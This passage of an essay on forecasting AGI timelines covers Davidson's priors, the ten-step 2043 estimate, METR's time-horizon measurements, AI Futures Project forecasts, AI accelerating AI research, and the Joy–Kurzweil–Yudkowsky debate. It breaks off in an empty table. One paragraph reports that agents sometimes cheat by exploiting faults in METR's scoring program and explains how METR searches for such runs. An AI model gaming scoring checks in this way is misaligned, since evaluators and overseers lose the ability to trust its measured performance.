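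The weakest input to this approach is the chance that AGI had in 1957, because nobody can observe it and the projects that Davidson used for comparison may not resemble AGI. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the report, objected that AGI has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the approach useless. The approach still has a use, because anyone who thinks 8% is much too high or too low now has to name evidence about AI itself that justifies the difference.

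The rule also can't take progress into account. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar version with 1 in 300 will give it a 2.6% chance by the end of 2036, down from the 4.2% it gave at the end of 2020. The six years between brought GPT-4 and gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, but the rule counts them only as six more failures. The median date was 363 years away in 2020, and it moves two years later for every year that passes without AGI, twice as fast as under Platt's law.

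### The question about 2043

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI. One of its questions was whether AGI would arrive by 1 January 2043, just over twenty years away. FTX collapsed that November, and Open Philanthropy asked the same question in its own contest in 2023. It defined AGI, roughly, as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about human cost or less. The judges' estimates of the probability ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

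In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the probability at 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting competitions. They listed ten things that all had to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the ones before it on the list had happened.

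| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
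| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

None of the ten figures is outlandish on its own. But a forecaster who gave every step an 80% chance would get only 11% overall, and would need about 93% on each step to reach 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework of ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say it would be unfair if they had overlooked other routes to AGI or failed to raise the later estimates on the assumption that the earlier steps succeed, but they believe they avoided both mistakes.

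### Whether the steps are independent

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct even if the steps influence each other, as long as each estimate takes the earlier successes into account, which people find hard to do. Suppose AI requires five technical steps and is equally likely to be easy, with an 80% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 20% chance at each. Any single step then has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those without accounting for earlier successes gives 3%.

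The true chance that all five steps succeed is 16%. The first step has a 50% chance. If it succeeds, AI is probably easy, so the chance of the second rises to 68%, and the last three should get 76%, 79% and 80%. A forecaster who considers each step afresh and gives each one 50% ends up with about 3%, which is too low by a factor of five, although each number looks reasonable.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did adjust for earlier successes. They assume that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories far faster than today's. They also make war and regulation more likely in that world, which lowers the result. But their estimates for the five technical steps don't rise much as the list goes on. If researchers had already invented algorithms that could learn any human job faster than people do, those algorithms could presumably work on robots and chip design, so 60% for the robots looks low. Allyn-Feuer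 and Sanders are pessimistic about AI speeding up hardware because the energy efficiency of chips is approaching physical limits. This is a reasonable argument about chips, but it applies less to robots.

### Whether the steps are necessary

The list fits a demanding reading of the contest's definition, under which machines must be doing most human work by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that an expensive superhuman AGI would not count. Vinge's Singularity could therefore happen in 2035, in a single data centre and at enormous cost, and their forecast of "no" would still be correct. Robots, mass production of chips and a price of $25 an hour are needed to replace the workforce, but not to build something more intelligent than people. They give the two software steps together a 24% chance.

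Even the second step may be unnecessary. As Hinton pointed out, a machine that learns slowly could compensate by having many copies of itself study in parallel. It also has to learn each job only once.

### What has been tested by late 2026

The lowest figure on the list, 16% for the running cost, depends on an unusual view of the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 ops, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of this, above or below. Hardware in 2023 was about five orders of magnitude too expensive for that much computing, and they expected it to improve by two at most. AGI would therefore have to run on at most a thousandth of the brain's computing. A bell curve over the orders of magnitude, fitted to their 80% range, gives a 17% chance of this, close to their 16%.

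If only the estimate for the brain is changed, to 10^15 ops, the same curve gives about 79% instead of 16%, and the overall probability rises from 0.4% to 2%. Experience since 2023 also suggests that cost is not the main obstacle. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observed that AI systems often either can't do a task on any realistic budget or can do it very cheaply compared with people. The harder remaining tasks may cost more, but 16% now looks much too low.

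Evidence on the other steps is more mixed. AI agents have written large, well-specified programs that would take a person weeks or months, which is evidence for the first step. The second is still uncertain because current systems do not learn on the job as people do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that uncertain returns would put investors off building enough chip factories, but the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached an annual rate of about $30 billion in December 2025, at least four times the rate a year earlier. Robots lag far behind, and manufacturers were making only about 10,000 humanoid robots a year at the time.

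War, pandemics and depressions have not stopped AI development so far. If the risk is the same every year, getting through roughly the first three years raises Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate from 0.40% to only about 0.44%. They expected the risk of war to grow as AGI came closer, so the increase should be even smaller.

### How each model handles ignorance

The models can be compared on the 2043 question, though they forecast slightly different events. Cotra gave no figure for 2043, but her figures of 10% for 2031 and 50% for 2052 suggest about a third. Davidson's figure comes from the calendar version of the rule, starting at the end of 2022.

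| Model | What has to exist | Chance by 2043 | Input that moves the result most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Affordable training for a transformative AI | About a third | Growth in effective compute: Epoch AI's figures move the median of the 2023 version from 2043 to 2030 |
| Davidson, calendar version | Programs that do virtually any cognitive task | 5% | Chance for the first year: from 2% (1 in 1,000) to 11% (1 in 100) |
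| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AGI doing most human work at $25 an hour | 0.4% | Running cost: 2.5% if this step were certain |

Cotra did not know which comparison with biology, or "anchor", was right, so she spread her weights over amounts of computing that differ by more than a factor of 10^14. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* summarises a review in which the economist David Roodman questioned averaging over so many anchors. If one anchor gives 10^30 and another gives 10^38, and both are measurements of the same quantity, the best estimate is near 10^34. But the truth is probably near one of the two figures if the anchors are rival theories, and then a weighted mixture is right. Cotra's anchors are mostly rival theories, so the mixture is defensible. However, she used single values for the trends in prices and methods, which Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the safety organisation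 Apollo Research, criticised in 2022 as overconfident. The largest error did come from one of those trends.

Davidson expressed nearly all his uncertainty through one number, the probability he assigned to the first year. Readers can therefore easily inspect the forecast and substitute a number they prefer. The low probability it gives for the near future comes from his choice of that number and isn't supported by any fact about AI.

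Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote "hard to say" beside both software steps and gave them 60% and 40%. Probabilities like these are reasonable ways to record doubt about a single step, but multiplying ten of them gives a near-zero chance that all ten steps succeed. If the ten were instead independent routes to AGI, any one of which would be enough, a 40% chance for each would make its arrival more than 99% likely. Vinge was confident of superhuman intelligence after listing four routes to it, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached the opposite conclusion by listing ten obstacles.

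## Forecasts from the measured progress of AI systems

The forecasting models of the early 2020s depend on numbers nobody could observe, such as the computing power a mind needs or the chance of AGI in 1957. AI systems can now do enough useful work for researchers to measure how fast they improve and extend the trend. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

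### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure it.

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed.
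2. An AI agent attempts every task six times, and a program checks the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the agent's chance of success at each length of task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

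The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of roughly two hours on METR's older set of tasks. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

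| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-measured fourteen models on a larger set of 228 tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little high.

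The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Some of this apparent acceleration comes from a change in the set of tasks. With the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The newer set lowered the estimated horizon for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

Even people who follow the measurements closely have underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

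### From twelve hours to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 14 times the horizon of Opus 4.6, so reaching it would take 3.8 doublings. The table starts from that model's release in February 2026 and uses METR's central estimate and both ends of the interval. It also includes a column for tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks, if Opus 4.6 was at 5.3 hours | Month-long tasks, at 12 hours | Month-long tasks, at 66 hours | Year-long tasks, at 12 hours |
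|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 | November 2027 |
| Four months | October 2027 | May 2027 | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| Seven months | December 2028 | April 2028 | November 2026 | May 2030 |

Starting from the central estimate, the dates forecast by the fastest and slowest trends differ by fifteen months for month-long tasks and by two and a half years for year-long ones. Uncertainty about the starting point matters at least as much. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 66 hours, the best models could already do month-long tasks half the time. That seems unlikely, since Benjamin Todd recently estimated the horizon of the most powerful models at 30 to 40 hours, extrapolating from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

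All of these dates assume exponential growth. In 2025 METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves and found that the exponential fitted much better. Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because an agent that can plan, check and correct its own work for a year may need few new skills to continue for ten. A few years of data can't rule out this faster growth.

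### What the horizon leaves out

A 50% chance of success is too low for most work that nobody checks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% reliability as about four hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

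The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can check the answer. METR says its timings reflect how long a new employee or a freelancer would take, and an expert who already knows the project may be as much as ten times faster. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so an agent could manage a day of programming but only minutes of some other kind of work.

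METR has few long tasks. Its January set contained 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other times were estimates. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable, so they can't show whether a new model is at 20 hours or 60.

Agents sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses software to search for such runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. A cheat that the reviewers miss makes the measured horizon too long. Counting every cheat as a failure can make it too short, because the agent might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut.

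METR tried to address some of these gaps in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for this weakness is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well in mathematics and programming but is hard when success takes years to confirm or nobody can define it.

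### Success rates on real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for agents doing the work of the company's own researchers. The first two rows below give these rates. The last two rows come from fitting METR's formula to them, treating the groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
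| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough because two points are very few for fitting a curve, but they may help explain why people disagree so much about the pace of progress. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly moved, so agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

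Naam concentrates on the 80% horizon, which he puts at about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies, so he expects the gap to keep widening. This gap is a strong objection to using the benchmark to predict when companies can leave agents unsupervised. It is a weaker objection to forecasts that AI will speed up research, because a researcher can run several agents at once and discard the failures. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the OpenAI figures, reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four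 agents at a time.

The same article notes that OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The success rates would understate progress if staff handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Agents also did better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

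### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, centers its forecasts on the automation of AI research. In April 2025 he and four others, including Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a company automates programming early in 2027, uses the result to automate the rest of its research, and has superintelligence by about the end of the year. The writers' own median dates were somewhat later than those in the scenario.

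The Project now divides the route into stages.

- With an **automated coder**, the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a **superhuman AI researcher**, it would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is better than the best human experts at virtually every task.
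- **Superintelligence** goes well beyond that.

Each stage is supposed to speed up the research that leads to the next. An automated coder lets researchers run more experiments, but people still choose which ones are worth running. Once machines also have this "research taste", human thinking no longer slows the process, but limited computing power and the time experiments take still do.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the Project stopped relying on time horizons alone because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The Project preferred to start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and to assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder.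 The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so his forecast is May 2028.

The least reliable input is the current uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated 4 on average. Starting from 1.04 moves the forecast date to April 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

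The three forecasters' overall medians for the arrival of an automated coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming companies go as fast as they can. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The Project has also compared *AI 2027* with events. It first estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in August 2026 it raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. If the whole scenario ran at 65% of the predicted pace from April 2025, superintelligence would arrive around May 2029 instead of December 2027. At 90%, it would arrive in spring 2028. These delays are small for such a dramatic forecast, but the part of the scenario that can be checked so far consists mostly of better agents and more spending, and the stages in which machines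 take over research are still to come.

### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index,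 which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of its current level to the use of AI.

This is the best evidence so far that the kind of feedback Good described has begun, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Naam thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears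 to explain much of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own warning that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast.

Outsiders can't check the most important part because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The interviews and surveys don't help much either. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR called this very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right about their own work, a company whose staff worked twelve times as fast could progress only twice as fast if it spent most of its time waiting for experiments.

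Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's figures are less alarming. In September 2026 it said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own version of the Epoch index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the whole field since late 2024. OpenAI's specialists also said that most of the key ideas behind its latest models came from people. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents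 now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions that the company's figures for increased research activity do not by themselves establish faster scientific progress.

AI can also speed up research without causing an explosion, because research may get harder faster than AI speeds it up. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself. METR later found a larger speed-up, which makes this conclusion less certain but doesn't refute it, because one doubling of pace doesn't show whether another will follow.

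Another paper from that September discussed the possibility of an intelligence explosion. It had more than twenty authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They reported that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. If such a project takes one person three months, the horizon would have to grow from 12 hours to 500 by then, doubling a little more often than every five and a half months. That is slower than the recent trend but faster than the long-run one. The paper is notable mainly for who signed it, since researchers at competing companies rarely sign the same warning.

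### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within days. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. METR's figures implied a factor of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said this put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The new figure covers only how much AI contributes to research, so it is consistent with the group's earlier grading, which compared the general pace of events with the scenario.

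They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that outperforms top human experts will arrive before 2028. For comparison, the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave about a 40% chance of a less demanding kind of AGI by 2050.

The Project used several methods to reach these dates. It extended the recent growth in research taste in a straight line, which gave July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. The Project then ran its full model many times and kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which gave a median of February 2027. When it also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median moved later.

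Nearly all of these methods depend on data from one company, and METR's estimate has the most influence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If the true speed-up is 1.3, most of them will be wrong. The forecasters say that they published quickly, may have made modelling errors, and have not worked out why their earlier model failed. When a model gave a result less than a 4% chance, that result is a reason to doubt the model, but also to recheck the measurement.

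Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he thinks other forecasters have moved slightly too far toward early dates. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the default expectation. He had expected a report of this kind, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, and he thinks anyone who changed their forecast a lot because of it should have done so earlier.

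### Grounds for expecting slower progress

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027 because companies can't repeat one source of recent gains. Part of the fast progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, which at first used a tiny share of the computing that went into each model. A company that raises this share from 1% to 50% gives reinforcement learning fifty times as much computing without increasing the total. The share can then at most double, and after that the computing for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

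The 89-day doubling time might be temporary, for the reason Ord gives. If it returned to seven months, the forecast date for AI systems completing year-long tasks would move from late 2027 to 2030. METR looked for limits of this sort at Anthropic and saw no evidence of any that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it was not confident in that finding, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Researchers may also find another source of gains, as they did when they turned to reinforcement learning.

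### The step that no benchmark measures

The measurements show that AI systems complete longer and longer technical tasks and probably help at least one company improve its models faster. No measurement covers the step from there to superhuman intelligence. METR defines a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so its scale excludes tasks that no person can do. A machine could complete every task in the set and be no more intelligent than a good engineer who never gets tired. Capability indexes have a similar gap. They are built from tests whose answers people already know or can check, and no score on them corresponds to superintelligence.

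The AI Futures Project bridges this gap with a model. It estimates how much research taste improves as effective compute grows and how much that speeds up research, then projects the feedback between them forward. These estimates are reasonable guesses, but they are based on experience with machines less able than the best human researchers. METR's tests of judgement, on which models still do badly, come closest to measuring what is missing, because an AI must recognise which questions are worth asking to take over research.

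## Who was alarmed by a near date, and who welcomed it

People who accept the same date can draw opposite conclusions from it. In 2000 Bill Joy, Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky all thought that machines more intelligent than people could exist within about thirty years. Joy wanted researchers to give up some of the work leading to them, Kurzweil wanted the work to continue with safeguards, and Yudkowsky wanted it to go faster. They disagreed mainly about what the world would gain or lose by waiting.

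### Joy and the year 2030

Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recounts meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 and hearing a strong argument that they were close. The philosopher John Searle, who was with them, replied that it could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Even if Searle was right about consciousness, the concern would remain, because a machine could outdo people without being conscious.

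The date became more believable to Joy in 1999, when a physicist told him that engineers could now make circuits from single molecules. He had expected Moore's law to run out around 2010, but he now concluded that progress could continue for another thirty years. By 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which implies a doubling every eighteen months. He thought this would be enough to make an intelligent robot possible.

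This forecast is for hardware parity and adds no time for the software. Joy had spent twenty years trying to make software reliable, with limited success. That experience led him to expect that people would build the machines, but badly, though another engineer might have taken it as a reason to doubt the date.

He was most afraid of things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine that can reproduce may spread after a single accident. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large factories, whereas he expected that a small group or even one person could misuse these newer technologies with knowledge alone.

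Joy rejected settling other planets as a response to the danger because it would abandon most of humanity, and he rejected defensive shields because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, meaning limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which treaties later extended to other countries. The example is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder for robotics and genetics, because companies develop them for sale and would have to open their work to inspectors.

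Joy thought thirty years was a short time because he had the history of the atomic bomb in mind. The physicists at Los Alamos began their work because Hitler might get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered, partly because the first test was so close. Scientists did not begin the Pugwash conferences on arms control until 1957, which Joy considered about fifteen years too late. He wanted the discussion about intelligent machines to start before anyone had a working project to defend.

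### Visitors due in a few decades

A more famous warning came from the physicist Stephen Hawking in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), an article he wrote with Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek when a film about a superintelligent computer was in cinemas. They asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but the four scientists wrote that this was more or less how people were responding to AI. They said there was little serious research on the risks outside a few non-profit institutes.

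The article mentions a "few decades" only as part of the comparison. It makes no forecast and does not ask for delay. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) described it as a call for more research on the possible risks, which is a much smaller demand than Joy's.

The comparison to an alien visit is a good answer to the idea that something decades away needs no attention, but it is misleading in other ways. The aliens have announced that they are coming, while nobody can be sure when or whether superhuman machines will exist. The aliens also choose their own date and purposes. People will build the machines, so they may be able to influence both, including by postponing the machines' arrival.

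### Why Vinge did not propose a delay

Vinge would have preferred superhuman intelligence to be a thousand years away rather than twenty, but he did not think anyone could postpone it, because competition would defeat a ban. He also thought that a hard takeoff would leave almost no time for planning. If he was right on both points, people can't delay the first superhuman machine or correct their mistakes after it arrives, so they have only the years before it to prepare. This makes a near date alarming even to someone who doesn't want to stop the research.

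He was also unsure that people would be safer without the machines. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to use the hardware they have. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts wander their care homes asking where the Singularity is. Vinge thought the slower pace might give people time to catch up with what they already know, but that their chances of surviving the century might get worse because the threats of war and environmental damage would remain. He called a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War very plausible.

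In 1998, Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from writers and researchers. One of them, the novelist David Brin, thought a singularity was highly likely because he found the alternative "simply too awful to accept". The means of mass destruction were spreading so fast, he argued, that everyone was doomed without a rapid growth in wisdom. His argument gives a reason to hope for a singularity but doesn't show that one is likely.

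### Kurzweil's reply to Joy

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real. In *Promise + Peril*, a reply published that October, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy in public against people who thought such technologies impossible. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a chance of failure of almost one half. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Joy cites as a pessimist, had put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, so he and Kurzweil could have held the same estimate.

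What Kurzweil rejected was the remedy. He gave three reasons for thinking that giving up whole fields of research would make things worse:

- People would lose the benefits. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers had cancelled every bioengineered treatment because somebody might misuse the same methods.
- The research could not be separated from the rest of technology. Nanotechnology, the building of devices from individual atoms and molecules, was the result of a general trend towards smaller parts, which many unconnected projects were following for different purposes.
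- Work would continue in secret, out of reach of regulators, and the least responsible people would end up with all the expertise.

He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, or giving up particular designs. For example, nanotechnologists could agree not to build machines that reproduce in a natural environment, or could make every self-copying machine fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted regulation, police surveillance and technical defences. He drew some confidence from the response to computer viruses, because defenders had kept the damage to less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks.

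Kurzweil admitted that computer viruses are not usually deadly, but argued that people would respond far more intensely to one that was. This may be true, but the defenders of computer networks learned from many attacks that did limited harm. Improving a defence after each attack would not help if the first serious attack killed most of the defenders.

Kurzweil's safeguards also fit some of the dangers Joy describes better than others. A central server might control a microscopic machine with no intelligence of its own, but is much less likely to control a machine cleverer than the people who run the server. Early in his reply, Kurzweil repeats Joy's question of whether such robots would remain friendly, but he proposes nothing that specifically addresses it.

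Max More, a philosopher who championed using technology to improve human beings, was harsher. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He did not see how they could stop every company, state and hidden group from working on technologies that many people badly needed. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought that enforcing it would create a dystopia. Vinge made the same argument about competition but found the conclusion uncomfortable, while More treated it as a reason to stop discussing relinquishment.

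### Yudkowsky's plan to get there first

At twenty, Yudkowsky wanted superhuman intelligence to arrive sooner than others predicted. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out how a small group could bring it about by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Both dates were targets, and he thought neither was the most likely. His method was a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, which would use each improvement to make the next.

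He was in a hurry because of nanotechnology. For each important invention, he estimated when it would arrive if work continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at about 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers at about 2040. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to war, with armies developing nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could and using them for blackmail or attack. He thought most of the world's population would probably be casualties, and that there was a significant chance nobody would survive. He believed only a superhuman intelligence would have enough power to prevent this.

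AI therefore had to arrive about ten years ahead of its natural date. He thought this was possible because AI research is easy to invest in. Mind copying would have had to arrive thirty years early, which he considered practically impossible. He ruled it out, even though some of his readers would have trusted a former human more than a program. People could not "afford to be picky", he wrote, over which sort of Singularity they got. He also wanted his supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to find ways around any rules that passed. In an extreme case, the project could move to Australia or China.

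The plan's method for choosing between actions is to list the possible futures, estimate how each action changes their probabilities, multiply each probability by the value of that future, and choose the action with the highest total. The method is sound, but the result depends on whether "the Singularity" counts as one future or several. The table shows this with invented figures. In both rows, the world either has a nanotechnological war or gets superintelligence first.

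| | War comes first | Superintelligence comes first | Good outcome, if superintelligence always turns out well | Good outcome, if it turns out well 60% of the time when hurried and 90% when not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
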